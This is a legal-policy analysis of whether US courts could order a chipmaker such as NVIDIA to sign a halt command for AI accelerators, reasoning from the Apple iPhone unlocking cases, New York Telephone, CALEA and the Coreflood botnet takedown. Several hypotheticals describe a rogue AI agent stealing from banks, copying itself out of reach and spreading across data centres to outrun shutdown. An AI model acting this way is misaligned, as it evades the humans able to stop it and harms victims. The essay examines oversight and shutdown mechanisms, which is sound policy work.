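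Nvidia's Sentry restricts an AI agent's access, whereas a signed halt command would stop an accelerator from computing. Lacsina's *Nvidia builds hardware 'kill switch' to stop AI agents that go rogue* calls Sentry a safety net and distinguishes it from a universal off-switch, although the headline makes it sound like a reversal of the company's position.

Sentry also differs in who controls it. NVIDIA describes safety as a responsibility shared by laboratories, businesses and hardware providers, and its press release of 1 December 2026 presented its latest agent products as giving organisations more control over how their agents operate. This fits the 2025 statement, which accepted optional features under the user's control. A government that wanted to use Sentry in an emergency would therefore probably have to approach the organisation running the agents, and NVIDIA's signature would not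 be enough.

### Who else could stop the chips

Several other parties could interrupt an AI system, often more easily than the chipmaker. *AI Kill Switches*, by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, sorts the possible interventions into levels, from the hardware and buildings up to the software and communications through which AI systems act. The paper, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published in November 2026, calls whoever has technical control at each level the "intervention owner", whether or not that party developed or owns the technology.

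A network-level intervention might block one address or disconnect many, and an infrastructure-level one might disconnect one chip or an entire data centre. Feldgoise and colleagues advise officials to find out where an incident is coming from, which action would stop it with the least disruption, and who can take that action.

Many incidents could be handled without the chipmaker. If a criminal is misusing a commercial AI model, the model's provider can cut off the account. If the chips involved are in a known data centre, the operator can disconnect them, and officials can go there in person if the operator refuses.

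The chipmaker's help would matter more if an AI system had spread to many data centres and officials could not contact all the operators in time, because a built-in halt could stop every chip that was still connected. The chipmaker's help would also matter if someone were running chips in secret, but only an expiring licence would reliably stop those. NVIDIA says its GPUs have no such remote control, so a judge considering an order today would have to ask what NVIDIA's signature could achieve that the data-centre operators could not.

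## Does the All Writs Act let a court order a company to sign?

Pym's order to Apple rested on the All Writs Act. The Act lets federal courts issue writs (formal written orders) to support their own jurisdiction, as long as each order is "necessary or appropriate" for that purpose and fits what the Act calls "the usages and principles of law". A government that wanted a chipmaker to sign a halt command before Congress had legislated would probably start with the same statute.

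Congress passed the Act in 1789 so that the new federal courts could work without a statute for every procedure. Apple's lawyers gave the example of a prisoner called to testify. A statute lets the court summon him but doesn't cover where he sleeps if his testimony runs into a second day, so the Act lets the judge decide.

### Three conditions

Orenstein (2016), in *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc*, identified three conditions in the All Writs Act. An order must be in aid of the court's jurisdiction, necessary or appropriate for that purpose, and agreeable to the usages and principles of law. A judge may issue an order that meets all three, but does not have to.

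An order under the Act must aid the court's jurisdiction, which means it has to serve a case the court already has power to hear. In both Pym's case and Orenstein's, a court had issued a search warrant, and Apple's help would let agents carry it out. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), a court had allowed the FBI to record the numbers dialled in a suspected gambling operation and had ordered the telephone company to help. Four Supreme Court justices dissented, arguing that such an order aids the agents rather than the court, because a judge who authorises a search has no interest of her own in what the agents find. The majority called this distinction "specious" and upheld the order. Orenstein found the dissent persuasive but had to follow the majority.

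"Necessary or appropriate" is a loose test, and Orenstein thought the request to Apple passed it easily. Judges examine necessity and the burden on the company more closely when they decide whether to use the power.

Orenstein ruled for Apple on the remaining requirement, that an order be "agreeable to the usages and principles of law." He wrote that earlier cases offered "little if any guidance" on what that phrase meant for a company with no part in the crime.

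### A flexible power or a gap-filler

In the California case, the U.S. Department of Justice read the phrase broadly, arguing that courts keep a flexible power to issue the orders their cases need until Congress takes it away. It cited *Bank of the United States v. Halstead* (1825), in which the Supreme Court declined to limit court procedure to what existed in 1789. It also relied on *Price v. Johnston* (1948), in which the Court said that law "expands and develops as new problems arise". The Court had later relied on *Price* in *New York Telephone*. In 1980 the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bound Pym, applied *New York Telephone* to an order that made a telephone company program its computers to trace calls.

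The government reads the Act as giving way only to a statute that deals specifically with the matter. That limit comes from *Pennsylvania Bureau of Correction v. U.S. Marshals Service* (1985), in which the Supreme Court refused to let a judge use the Act to make federal marshals transport state prisoners.

Apple argued that the Act covers only the traditional writs of the common law, the body of law that English and American judges built up case by case. It said a court could adjust the form of an old writ but could not invent a new one. Apple cited *United States v. Hayman* (1952), in which the Supreme Court looked "first to the common law" to decide which writs were allowed. In *Plum Creek Lumber Co. v. Hutton* (1979), the Ninth Circuit had said the Act gave judges no "roving commission" to order private parties to help the government.

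Apple also accused the prosecutors of misquoting Halstead. The prosecutors had inserted "[the Act]" where the Supreme Court was discussing "an execution", an old writ for enforcing a judgment by selling the debtor's property. Price was about the form of habeas corpus, another old writ. In Apple's view, neither case supported an order with no common-law equivalent, and the closest comparison to Pym's order was an order to perform personal services, which judges had long refused to issue. Courts do not usually force people to perform such services, even under a contract they have signed, and are especially reluctant when the work takes skill and judgment.

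Apple was right about Halstead, but its theory is hard to reconcile with New York Telephone. The Supreme Court upheld the order in that case without identifying any old writ that made a company lend its equipment to investigators. It came closest in a footnote about the citizen's traditional duty to help enforce the law.

Orenstein pointed out a different weakness in the government's reading. Courts already treat orders that Congress has prohibited as outside what is "necessary or appropriate". If every order that Congress has not prohibited is also "agreeable to the usages and principles of law", those words add nothing, but judges try to give every clause of a statute some effect.

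A lower court today has to follow New York Telephone, so it could hardly require a close common-law precedent for a new order. It would more likely ask how far the order departs from those that higher courts have upheld, which would depend partly on the type of halt. Writing new firmware is skilled work of the kind Apple described. Signing the command for a built-in halt takes little skill, though deciding whether to sign may take considerable judgment.

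### What CALEA had to do with a locked phone

Apple also argued that, even if the government was right about the All Writs Act, Congress had already dealt with the matter in the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA).

Congress passed CALEA because digital telephone networks were making wiretaps harder. The law requires telecommunications carriers to build systems that can isolate a customer's calls when a court authorises a wiretap, and it sets three limits on that duty.

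Under the design limit, CALEA does not authorise any law enforcement agency to require a "specific design of equipment, facilities, services, features, or system configurations". This limit protects providers of electronic communication services, manufacturers of telecommunications equipment and companies that support telecommunications providers. Another provision exempts "information services", which include electronic messaging and online storage. Under the encryption limit, a carrier does not have to decrypt a customer's communications unless it supplied the encryption and has what it needs to undo it.

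Apple argued that all three provisions supported its case. It said that offering iMessage and FaceTime made it a provider of electronic communication services, so no agency could dictate the design of its software. It said the same products also made it an information service, exempt from CALEA's duties. The law did not require telephone companies, its main targets, to create new ways to decrypt messages, and Apple argued that Congress could hardly have meant to let a court demand more of an exempt company. Apple quoted Louis Freeh, the FBI director in 1994, who had assured the Senate that companies need only hand over the data as they had it, and that if it was encrypted, "that is my problem".

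Prosecutors answered that CALEA governs what carriers must build in advance so that officials can intercept communications as they happen, whereas Farook's messages were already stored on a phone. They also argued that Apple was not acting as a communications provider when it wrote the iPhone's operating system, even if it was one when it ran FaceTime. They said Apple was not a manufacturer under CALEA either, because that term meant makers of the transmission and switching equipment used by carriers. Apple replied that the passcode protected the messages its services carried, and that those messages were part of what the FBI wanted.

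The government had the stronger argument about the design limit, which restricts only what "this subchapter" authorises law enforcement agencies to do. Pym was a judge, and she was not using CALEA. The limit stops officials from claiming that CALEA lets them dictate designs, but it doesn't obviously take a power away from courts.

Apple's stronger argument was that the laws, taken together, showed Congress had chosen not to impose this duty. Orenstein noted that Congress had legislated elsewhere about stored data, for example by requiring providers to preserve records when the government asks. Together, these statutes set out which companies must help investigators and how. None required Apple to unlock a phone, and Orenstein thought they were detailed enough to suggest that Congress had left the duty out on purpose.

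### When Congress declines to act

Apple also argued that Congress had refused to give the government this power. The FBI had spent years asking for a wider version of CALEA, often called CALEA II. According to press reports that Apple cited, officials had a draft with fines and deadlines for compliance, but they gave up in 2015 because they did not expect Congress to pass it. In August of that year, Robert Litt, the intelligence agencies' senior lawyer, wrote to colleagues that "the legislative environment is very hostile today".

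Prosecutors replied that nobody had even introduced a bill. They relied on *FTC v. Dean Foods Co.* (1966), in which the Federal Trade Commission asked an appeals court to block a merger while the commission reviewed it. Bills to give the commission that power had failed in two Congresses, and the appeals court concluded from this that it could not grant the request. The Supreme Court reversed because Congress's failure to act on the bills did not reduce the power courts already had under the All Writs Act.

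Congress might also have stayed silent because it thought the courts already had the power. Judges had been granting such orders for years, and Apple itself had told Orenstein that the question had seemed "somewhat settled".

Apple answered that Congress's silence means more when it has studied a problem closely and regulated everything around it. The Supreme Court reasoned this way in *Bob Jones University v. United States* (1983), when it took Congress's long failure to overturn a tax ruling as a sign of agreement.

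Dean Foods makes it difficult for a judge to rule against the government solely because Congress did not pass a bill. But the order in that case protected the appeals court's own ability to review the merger later, while an order to unlock a phone helps investigators collect evidence. A judge who wanted to distinguish the two could start with that difference.

### The iPhone in Brooklyn

Orenstein's case began with a drug investigation. In June 2014, federal agents searched Jun Feng's home in Queens, New York, and took an iPhone 5s running iOS 7, an older system that Apple could unlock without new software. The government waited more than a year to ask for a warrant to search the phone. The agents then could not get past the passcode, and neither could the FBI.

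Apple said it would unlock the phone if a court ordered it to, as it had done in at least 70 earlier cases. It also gave the agents technical wording for the order. On 8 October 2015 the government applied for the order under the All Writs Act. Most judges had signed such orders after hearing from the government alone, but Orenstein asked for Apple's views first.

Apple at first addressed only whether it could do the work and how much trouble it would be. Orenstein had to ask it separately whether the Act let him order the work. He had turned down a brief from the American Civil Liberties Union, partly because he thought Apple was better placed to argue that question.

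Three days after the hearing, Feng pleaded guilty. The government still wanted the phone unlocked, saying it might hold evidence about his suppliers and customers, and Orenstein agreed that the plea had not ended the dispute. By February 2016 the case was one of about a dozen pending in which Apple and the government disagreed over whether a court could make the company help unlock a device.

Orenstein refused the order on 29 February. He held that an order is not "agreeable to the usages and principles of law", as the Act requires, if it achieves something Congress has considered and declined to adopt. He thought the government's broader reading would give courts so much of Congress's role that the Act might be unconstitutional. He would also have refused as a matter of discretion, because Apple was too remote from the crime, the burden was unreasonable and the government had not shown that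 it needed Apple's help.

Orenstein's opinion supports only part of Apple's California argument. Apple had not claimed in Brooklyn that the order lacked a common-law precedent, and Orenstein wrote that Hayman had "no bearing" on the dispute before him. A chipmaker could cite his opinion on Congress's choices, but would need another source for the historical argument.

Prosecutors told Pym that Orenstein had ignored Dean Foods. They also pointed out that courts still use the Act to issue old writs in areas that Congress has regulated in great detail, such as appeals and challenges to convictions.

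The government appealed on 7 March, and the case went to District Judge Margo Brodie. She denied the application as moot on 25 April, three days after prosecutors told her they had the passcode, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc*.

### What case would a halt order serve?

In the 2016 dispute, the FBI already had a search warrant, which neither side contested. An order to halt AI accelerators might not be connected to any existing case, and the All Writs Act does not create one. To ask a court to make a chipmaker sign the command, the government would first have to identify the proceeding that the signature would aid.

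An order to sign a halt command would most resemble the 2016 order if it helped carry out a warrant. Federal judges can authorise officers to seize property used to commit a crime, and the Supreme Court has defined a seizure as a meaningful interference with someone's possession of property. Stopping a chip remotely arguably fits that definition. If criminals were using specific, identified accelerators to attack a bank, a judge might issue a warrant for those chips and then order the maker to sign a halt command to carry out the warrant.

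A warrant has to describe particular things, and usually only reaches property in the judge's own district. A built-in halt that lists each chip's identification number could provide that description. A warrant to stop every chip of one model, regardless of its location or use, would look like the general searches that the Fourth Amendment was written to prevent. Chips abroad would raise a further problem because US warrants do not ordinarily authorise seizures in other countries.

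The government could instead sue for an injunction, a civil order to do something or stop doing it, but it would need a legal ground for the suit. Federal statutes let it sue to stop certain frauds and unlawful interceptions of communications. Those statutes would cover an AI agent that was stealing bank passwords, but not obviously a model that was copying itself to new machines or one that its developers merely feared. The Supreme Court upheld an injunction against the Pullman railway strike in 1895, in *In re Debs*, although no statute specifically provided for the suit. Government lawyers might argue that a dangerous AI system obstructs interstate commerce in a similar way, but they would be stretching a very old case.

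An injunction normally binds only the defendant, the defendant's agents and people actively working with them. A company that sold the chips years ago is none of these, but the All Writs Act could let a court order it to act. Under New York Telephone, courts can use the Act to give orders to outsiders who are in a position to frustrate a court's order, even if they have done nothing wrong.

A case against the operator therefore seems the most natural basis for a halt order. A judge would order the operator to shut down its system. If the operator refused or had lost control of the machines, the judge could order the chipmaker to help enforce that order. The government might need the chipmaker most when it did not know who the operator was, but courts have let the government sue people it could not name.

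### Orders to stop a botnet

A botnet is a network of computers that criminals control through malicious software, usually without the owners' knowledge. One called Coreflood had infected about 378,000 PCs by 2008, including machines in hospitals and government agencies, according to Krebs on Security (2011). Its operators used it to steal banking passwords.

In April 2011 federal prosecutors in Connecticut filed a civil complaint against 13 unnamed defendants. Within a day or so they had warrants to seize the botnet's servers and internet addresses, along with a temporary restraining order that let them run substitute servers. When an infected computer in the United States contacted a substitute server for instructions, the server sent a command to stop the malicious software. The software was set to start again whenever someone restarted the computer, so the servers had to keep sending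 the command.

By 22 April, signals from infected computers had fallen by nearly 90 percent in the United States and by more than 75 percent abroad, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011). The government was not sending the command abroad, so the large fall there suggests that much of the improvement came from other measures. The seizures had stopped Coreflood from updating itself, which gave makers of antivirus software time to catch up.

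Coreflood shows that a US court will authorise a stop command to hundreds of thousands of machines very quickly and without asking their owners. The U.S. Department of Justice told a court in a later case that it had used the same legal authorities against Coreflood and GameOver Zeus, a botnet it disrupted in 2014. The FBI has since used warrants to remove malicious software remotely, from email servers in 2021 and from home and office routers in 2024.

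A chip halt would go further than Coreflood's stop command, which helped computer owners by ending a criminal program and left their machines running. Even so, prosecutors planned to uninstall the program only from the computers of victims who consented in writing. A halt command would stop owners' own work on their own hardware. The Coreflood defendants also never appeared in court to object, whereas companies with billions of dollars invested in accelerators would.

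The FBI also didn't need anyone's signature to stop Coreflood. Coreflood was an old botnet, and Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011) noted that, unlike many newer ones, it did not check that commands came from its operators. Once the government controlled the servers, the infected machines obeyed its commands. The court only had to permit officials to act, not force an unwilling company to help them. That kind of permission would not be enough to stop a chip that checks for its maker's signature.

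Microsoft's botnet cases are closer on that point. Since 2010 the company has sued unnamed hackers and asked courts to order domain registries, which keep the master lists of internet addresses, to disable or redirect the addresses they use. Microsoft has cited the All Writs Act as a reason the court can bind a registry that nobody accuses of wrongdoing. The registry's task resembles a built-in halt because it is a short technical act that only one company can perform.

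These orders are routine partly because registries rarely fight them, so they are weak precedents, like the unlocking orders Apple once obeyed. A registry also provides the hackers with a continuing service that it can stop. A chipmaker that issued expiring licences would be in much the same position. One that had sold its chips outright could argue that its involvement ended with the sale, though a signing key that still controls the chips would weaken that argument.

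### Would a chipmaker have Apple's defences?

CALEA would probably not help a chipmaker much. An AI accelerator does not carry the public's telephone calls or messages, and under the government's reading, a "manufacturer" in CALEA is a company that makes equipment for carriers. NVIDIA also sells networking hardware, so it might claim the design limit's protection for some products, but a halt command for its GPUs has nothing to do with wiretaps or decryption. Apple could argue that Congress had spent decades deciding how communications companies must help investigators, but Congress has no comparable body of law about stopping computers in an emergency.

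A chipmaker could argue that other laws, such as those on export controls and national emergencies, show how Congress wants the government to control advanced chips. This is a weaker version of Apple's argument, because those laws mostly concern who may buy chips or what the president may do, and contain little about courts ordering a maker to disable chips already sold.

Bills that propose an AI kill switch could change this. While such a bill is pending, the chipmaker could use the argument Orenstein accepted, that Congress is considering the power and has not granted it. The government would cite Dean Foods and would probably prevail on this point in most courts. Even so, asking Congress for the power would weaken the government's claim to have it already.

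If Congress passed a law setting out when officials could halt chips, that law would replace the All Writs Act in those situations, and the government could not use the Act to avoid the law's conditions. If Congress instead required makers to build a stop function but left open who could order its use, the government's position would be strong even on Apple's reading, because a judge who ordered the maker to use the function would be filling a gap in a scheme that Congress had approved. A ban on disabling chips without due process, like the one in the draft Chip Security Act, might allow a halt ordered after a hearing but not one ordered after the judge had heard only from the government.

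### What the Supreme Court has said since

The Supreme Court has not ruled on compelled technical help since the Apple cases, but three of its decisions affect the argument.

*Shoop v. Twyford* (2022) narrowed what counts as "necessary or appropriate". A judge had ordered Ohio under the Act to take a prisoner to hospital for brain scans that might help him challenge his conviction. The Supreme Court held that the order did not aid the judge's jurisdiction, because the prisoner had not shown that the court could consider the results. A government seeking a halt would likewise have to connect the chips it wanted to stop to the case before the judge. It could do that more easily for 500 chips running a criminal's software than for every accelerator in the country.

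In *A.A.R.P. v. Trump* (2025), the government was preparing to deport a group of Venezuelan detainees under a 1798 wartime law, and the courts might have been unable to help them once they were abroad. The Court barred the deportations even though no court had yet decided whether the men could sue as a group, and it cited the All Writs Act as its authority to preserve its jurisdiction. Government lawyers could compare the deportations to a dangerous model about to copy itself out of reach, and ask for a temporary halt so that a court could still decide the case. But the order in *A.A.R.P.* restrained a party to the case from acting and did not require an outsider to do work.

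*Trump v. CASA* (2025) favours Apple's side. The Court held that federal judges probably cannot issue injunctions that protect everyone in the country, because English and early American courts granted nothing similar when Congress created the federal courts in 1789. The power to grant injunctions, which was at issue in that case, comes from a different section of the 1789 law that contained the All Writs Act. A chipmaker would argue that judges should read both sections the same way and ask whether any remedy available in 1789 resembles an order to sign software.

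The government might respond by citing public nuisance law, under which courts have long ordered people to stop activities that endanger their neighbours. That would be a reasonable historical precedent for an order to the operator of a dangerous AI system. It is harder to find an old case in which a court ordered a toolmaker that had done nothing wrong to disable a tool it had already sold.

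## How much help can a court demand from a company?

Even when the All Writs Act lets a court order a company to help, the judge must decide whether the particular demand is reasonable. Judges rely on three questions from *New York Telephone*, the 1977 case that prosecutors cited against Apple: how far removed the company is from the matter, how heavy the burden would be, and whether the company's help is necessary.

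### A betting ring and two telephone lines

In March 1976 the FBI suspected that an illegal gambling business was operating from an address on East 14th Street in Manhattan. A federal judge let agents attach pen registers to two telephones there for up to 20 days. A pen register recorded the numbers dialled from a telephone, but not what the callers said or whether anyone answered. The judge also ordered the New York Telephone Company to give the agents whatever technical help they needed, and told the FBI to pay for it at the usual rates.

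The company agreed to most of this. It told the agents where to find the two lines and offered to identify the right wires. But it refused to lease them the spare lines they needed to put the devices out of sight, and suggested that they run their own cables from the apartment. Agents searched the neighbourhood for four days and found nowhere to run cables without alerting the gamblers, who were watching for surveillance. After failing to get the order suspended, the company supplied the lines and continued its appeal.

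The appeals court sided with the company. It accepted that the work was simple and that the pen registers were useless without it, but it feared a precedent that would let courts "impress unwilling aid on private third parties". In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices disagreed. They held that a court can give orders to people who have neither done wrong nor acted to hinder justice, if those people are "in a position to frustrate" its earlier orders. However, the court may not impose unreasonable burdens on them.

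Lawyers now sort the U.S. Supreme Court majority's reasons for upholding this order into the three New York Telephone factors. The company was close to the matter because gamblers were probably using its lines for a continuing crime. As a regulated utility with a duty to serve the public, it had little interest in refusing. The burden was slight, since the FBI was paying and the work caused no disruption. The company already used pen registers to check bills and detect fraud, so the majority thought their use "by no means offensive to it". The company's help was necessary because there was "no conceivable way" to carry out the surveillance without it.

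All three factors favoured the FBI, so the justices did not have to decide how a judge should weigh them when they conflict, or how much work a court can require of a company.

Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote the main dissent, thought the majority had forgotten that federal courts have limited powers. He compared the order to the writs of assistance that British customs officers had used in the colonies to search at will and demand help from bystanders. Those writs were one cause of the American Revolution. In 2002 Stevens was still asking the Court to overrule the decision, but it never has.

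### How close Apple was to the case

Prosecutors argued that Apple was close enough to the case simply because Farook's phone probably held evidence of his crimes. But they relied more heavily on code signing, which gave Apple control over what could run on every phone it had sold. Under its licence, Apple could also send signed updates if the owner agreed, and it continued to receive data from the phones. The U.S. Department of Justice called this "suzerainty", a feudal lord's authority over his vassals, and said Apple "cannot now pretend to be a bystander". Unlike New York Telephone, Apple had also built the barrier that was stopping the FBI.

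Apple (2016) answered that it did not own or possess the phone and had no existing way to read it. It had no part in the crime, which had ended months earlier. In the cases the government cited, an outsider's property or services were probably helping a criminal or fugitive at the time. One court had ordered a bank to hand over records of a credit card that might be supporting a fugitive. Another had ordered an apartment complex to share security footage because a fugitive might return there. Apple said no court had found that licensing software to a customer was enough to connect a company closely to a crime. Under the government's theory, any maker that kept a connection to its products after sale would remain tied to their buyers "in perpetuity".

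Apple was remote from the shooting, but it had created the obstacle to the search. The Supreme Court's phrase about people "in a position to frustrate" an order favours the government here, because Apple alone held the signing key and could block the search by refusing to help. But if a company counts as close whenever officials can't do without its help, the first factor, remoteness, adds almost no protection beyond the necessity factor. A judge who wanted remoteness to be a separate test would look for a further link, such as a crime in progress that depends on the company's product.

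### Ten engineers for a month

Apple estimated that GovtOS would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. That is between 12 and 40 weeks of one person's work:

6 employees × 2 weeks = 12 person-weeks

10 employees × 4 weeks = 40 person-weeks

Prosecutors replied that Apple had about 100,000 employees and took in more than $200 billion a year, and they offered to pay its reasonable costs. Apple therefore had little reason to object to the amount of labour involved. Its stronger objection was that no court had used the All Writs Act to make a company create software it did not already have.

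The government's best answer was a case usually called Mountain Bell. In 1978 tax investigators wanted to identify the people telephoning a suspected bookmaker, and a judge ordered the telephone company to trace the calls. Its technicians had to program twelve computers, and each traced call used two and a half times as much machine time as a normal one. The Ninth Circuit upheld the order in *United States of America v. Mountain States Telephone & Telegraph Company* (1980). In the Apple dispute, prosecutors said the ruling showed that a court could make an unwilling company write code.

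Apple said "programming" meant something different in those days. In Phoenix it meant a technician typing at a teletypewriter. A similar case about Bell companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, known as Penn Bell, supports Apple. According to the Third Circuit's *In the Matter of the Application of the United States of America* (1979), typing in a trace took less than a minute on the most modern equipment. The companies in both cases also traced calls without a court order, for instance when customers received threatening or annoying calls. Prosecutors pointed out that somebody must have spent longer developing the tracing programs, but the companies already had those programs before any judge asked for a trace.

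Apple's argument was stronger. The telephone cases show that a court can make a company use a function it already has, even if only the company's own technicians can operate it, but not that a court can make the company build a new one. They would therefore support an order to a chipmaker whose chips already had a halt function, but not to one that would have to write new firmware, as Apple would have had to.

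Both appeals courts also left room for a company to win. The Third Circuit warned that a tracing order might one day be so burdensome that the company's independence "must prevail", though the orders it was reviewing had required only simple computer runs. On older telephone equipment, a technician had to trace the call by hand through the exchange, which took 10 to 15 minutes and rarely worked. The Ninth Circuit called its holding "a narrow one" and said it depended partly on Mountain Bell being a regulated public utility, which Apple and NVIDIA are not.

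### Danger, distaste and repeated requests

A risk can also count as a burden. In *Plum Creek* (1979), federal workplace inspectors wanted a lumber company's employees to wear large monitoring devices in its sawmill. The devices could distract the workers or catch in the machinery, and the company would have had to pay for any accidents. The Ninth Circuit refused to order the company to cooperate. The U.S. Department of Justice distinguished this case from Apple's, arguing that the devices would only have made the inspection quicker, while Apple's help was essential and put no employee in physical danger. Apple argued from the same case that judges should consider what might go wrong later as well as the immediate work. For Apple, that meant the risk of someone stealing GovtOS.

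Mountain Bell had also argued that traces were risky. Its expert testified that traces could not shut down the network by themselves but might do so in combination with other problems. The judges rejected this argument because the company had not shown that a breakdown was likely. A company can therefore object to an order because of a future danger, but it needs evidence of that danger.

Apple also said that writing GovtOS would be "offensive", borrowing the Supreme Court's word. Prosecutors answered that Apple had no general objection to programming and that its customer, the county, wanted the phone unlocked. They noted that New York Telephone had made a similar argument in 1977, telling the justices that protecting privacy was "fundamental to the telephone business". New York Telephone lost because it used pen registers itself. That suggests judges should give more weight to what a company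 does than to what its lawyers say it believes. Apple still had a good argument on that test, since it had never built anything like GovtOS.

The same test would produce different results for different chipmakers. NVIDIA has publicly opposed kill switches, so it could plausibly call an order to create one offensive. A competitor that had already built a stop function and used it to disable stolen chips could hardly make that objection to an order to sign another command.

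The two sides also disagreed about whether later orders counted toward the burden on Apple. Comey had told Congress that he would "of course" return to the courts if Apple lost, and Apple quoted testimony about thousands of other phones. Prosecutors said a judge should consider only the order in front of her. They relied on a footnote in *New York Telephone*, in which the justices gave the prospect of similar orders to the company as a reason to decide the case even though the surveillance had finished, but did not count those future orders as part of the burden. Prosecutors also noted that Apple already handled large numbers of official requests, including 27,000 for information about devices in the first half of 2015.

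Apple replied that the judges in Mountain Bell had considered the risk of a malfunction "in conjunction with other court-ordered traces". The phrase helps Apple because it shows that the burdens of separate orders can add up. But the judges used it in finding that the phone company had not proved its point, so it only weakly supports refusing a first order because others might follow.

Repeated halts would probably add little labour for a chipmaker, so Apple's argument about foreign governments would be more useful to it. Apple warned that if it built GovtOS for the FBI, other countries would demand it too. A chipmaker with a working halt command might likewise face orders from every country where it does business. The U.S. Department of Justice said the pressure on Apple came from its own choice to sell abroad, and that no court had treated such pressure as a burden under the Act.

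### Did the FBI have to ask everyone else first?

Apple took "no conceivable way" literally and argued that the government had to rule out every other route into the phone, including help from other agencies. It quoted Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism official, who said every expert he knew believed the National Security Agency could get in. In Congress, Representative Darrell Issa had asked Comey about several methods, and Comey could not say whether the FBI had tried them. Apple added that if courts helped the FBI whenever it lacked a skill, the FBI would have no reason to acquire the skill.

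Prosecutors said Apple was reading the phrase out of context. They argued that agents in 1976 could have installed the pen registers without the company, though not discreetly. They also found no sign that the FBI had "enlisted the entire federal government" to look for alternatives in that case. The All Writs Act covers orders that are "necessary or appropriate", a looser standard than absolute necessity.

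The government's reading fits the facts of *New York Telephone* better, because the Court did not count an alternative that would have ruined the investigation. But the FBI in that case had searched for four days, and the justices called its search "exhaustive". The inspector general later found that the FBI's 2016 search fell well short of that. Even under the government's looser standard, a judge could reasonably expect officials to ask the people most likely to know of another method before telling her that only one company could help.

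### The factors applied to a halt

Suppose an AI agent is stealing money from banks, using 500 accelerators in a commercial data centre. A judge has ordered the operator to shut it down, but the operator has lost control of the machines, so the government wants an order against the chipmaker. The table compares the four designs with the order Apple faced.

| Design | What the maker must do | How close the maker is | Burden | Whether its help is necessary |
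|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovtOS, 2016 | Write and sign new software | Sold the phone and controls its software; the crime is over | 12 to 40 person-weeks, plus the risk of theft | The FBI thought so, but a vendor found another way |
| New-firmware halt | Write, test and sign new firmware | Sold the chips and controls their firmware; the crime is continuing | Weeks or months of work, plus the danger of faulty code | Doubtful, because anyone able to install it could cut the power |
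| Built-in halt | Sign a short command | Closer, because it kept a way to stop the chips | Minutes of work, but possibly heavy losses for customers | Yes, if nobody can cut the power in time and the command can still reach the chips |
| Expiring licence | Stop signing renewals for the 500 chips | Closest, because each renewal keeps the agent running | No extra work, but similar losses for customers | Yes for hidden chips, but too slow for a sudden emergency |
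| Split key | Provide one of several required signatures | Depends on the design; no holder has full control | Minutes for each holder | One signature achieves nothing unless enough others sign |

In every row of the table, the chipmaker is closer to the matter than Apple was, because the danger is continuing. Farook's phone only stored possible evidence, while the accelerators are being used to commit the thefts, much as New York Telephone's lines were being used for the bets. The Supreme Court also thought it mattered that New York Telephone knew about the gambling when it refused to help. A chipmaker would know about the thefts once officials told it.

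The comparison is imperfect because New York Telephone owned its lines, while a chipmaker has usually sold its chips. This matters least if the chipmaker signs a new licence every week, because the court would only be ordering it to stop supplying licences the thieves needed.

A court can also forbid a company from doing something more easily than it can order the company to do work. A judge who forbids a chipmaker from renewing licences does not have to supervise engineers or assess their work. The chipmaker might object that it had promised its customers a steady supply of licences, but that objection concerns losses rather than forced labour.

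### Losses that fall on customers

For a built-in halt, the engineers' time barely matters. The important costs fall on people who rely on the chips, and they depend on how many chips the order covers. If an accelerator rents for $3 an hour, an assumed figure, a day's halt costs:

500 chips × $3 × 24 hours = $36,000

1,000,000 chips × $3 × 24 hours = $72 million

The maker's work is about the same in both cases, since signing a longer list takes little extra time. Lost rent is also only part of the harm, because some of the million chips might help run hospital scanners or other equipment that people cannot safely do without.

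Whether a judge should count those losses is debatable. In 2016 prosecutors said that possible harm to outsiders was not a burden on Apple. But judges in the telephone cases considered interference with the service, which callers would notice before the company did. The order in Mountain Bell limited tracing to daytime hours and required "a minimum of interference to the telephone service".

A later dispute concerned a communication system in luxury cars that could also be used to listen to conversations inside. The Ninth Circuit ruled that the FBI could not make the provider enable this listening if it disrupted the service too much, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *FBI Can’t Use Automobile Communication System if Surveillance Disables Service* (2003). The judges were applying the wiretap statute, which requires companies to help with minimal interference to their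 service, so the ruling does not settle what the All Writs Act allows. Still, a chipmaker could use it to argue that courts should consider customers' losses. The government would answer that interruption was a side effect of the surveillance but is the whole purpose of a halt.

That answer works for the 500 chips the agent is using, but not for a million others whose owners have nothing to do with the thefts. A narrow list of chips would therefore help the government show that the order doesn't burden the company unreasonably, and would also satisfy the rules on warrants.

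A halt that required new firmware would impose the burden Apple complained of and add the risk of a harmful mistake. GovtOS was meant for one phone, but halt firmware might run on thousands of machines, and engineers working in a hurry could not test it on every configuration. A mistake might permanently damage chips or stop ones the judge had not listed. If those chips supported medical equipment, the mistake could create a risk of physical harm, like the one in the *Plum Creek* sawmill.

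### When one signature is not enough

With a split key, some holders may be beyond a US court's reach. Suppose again that four of six holders must sign, and that three are in the United States. If the chips have a built-in halt, a judge could order all three American holders to sign and still be one signature short. Each could argue that the order is neither necessary nor appropriate because it cannot stop the chips.

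An expiring licence reverses the result, because any three holders can block a renewal. A US court could forbid the three American holders to sign and so stop chips anywhere in the world, including chips owned in the other holders' countries, without any foreign holder's consent. Governments that want to prevent one country from acting alone would have to account for this when choosing how many holders each country has and how many must sign.

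### Cutting the power instead

In most halt cases, the government's main difficulty would be showing that the chipmaker's help is necessary. Apple's signature mattered in 2016 because the FBI had the phone and still couldn't read it. Officials who physically control a data centre can turn it off without a signature. If they know where the 500 chips are, a judge should ask why they have not cut the power or the network connection.

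*New York Telephone* would strengthen the government's case where those alternatives are too slow or too obvious. The FBI could have installed its devices in plain view in 1976, but the gamblers would have noticed and stopped. Similarly, if an AI agent had spread to 40 data centres, shutting them down one at a time might give it time to copy itself elsewhere. A signed command to all of them at once could be the only effective method, even though each building has an off-switch.

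Whether the order is necessary also depends on when it is sought. If officials disconnect a data centre to contain the agent, they may also block the command that triggers a built-in halt. The chipmaker's signed command would then be useful only if someone inside could deliver it, and that person could probably turn off the machines. For a halt that requires new firmware, the government could show necessity mainly after the machines were off, if it wanted to prevent someone from restarting the chips.

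The case for necessity is strongest when the chips are hidden and run on expiring licences, provided the maker knows which licences they use.

### A hearing before the halt

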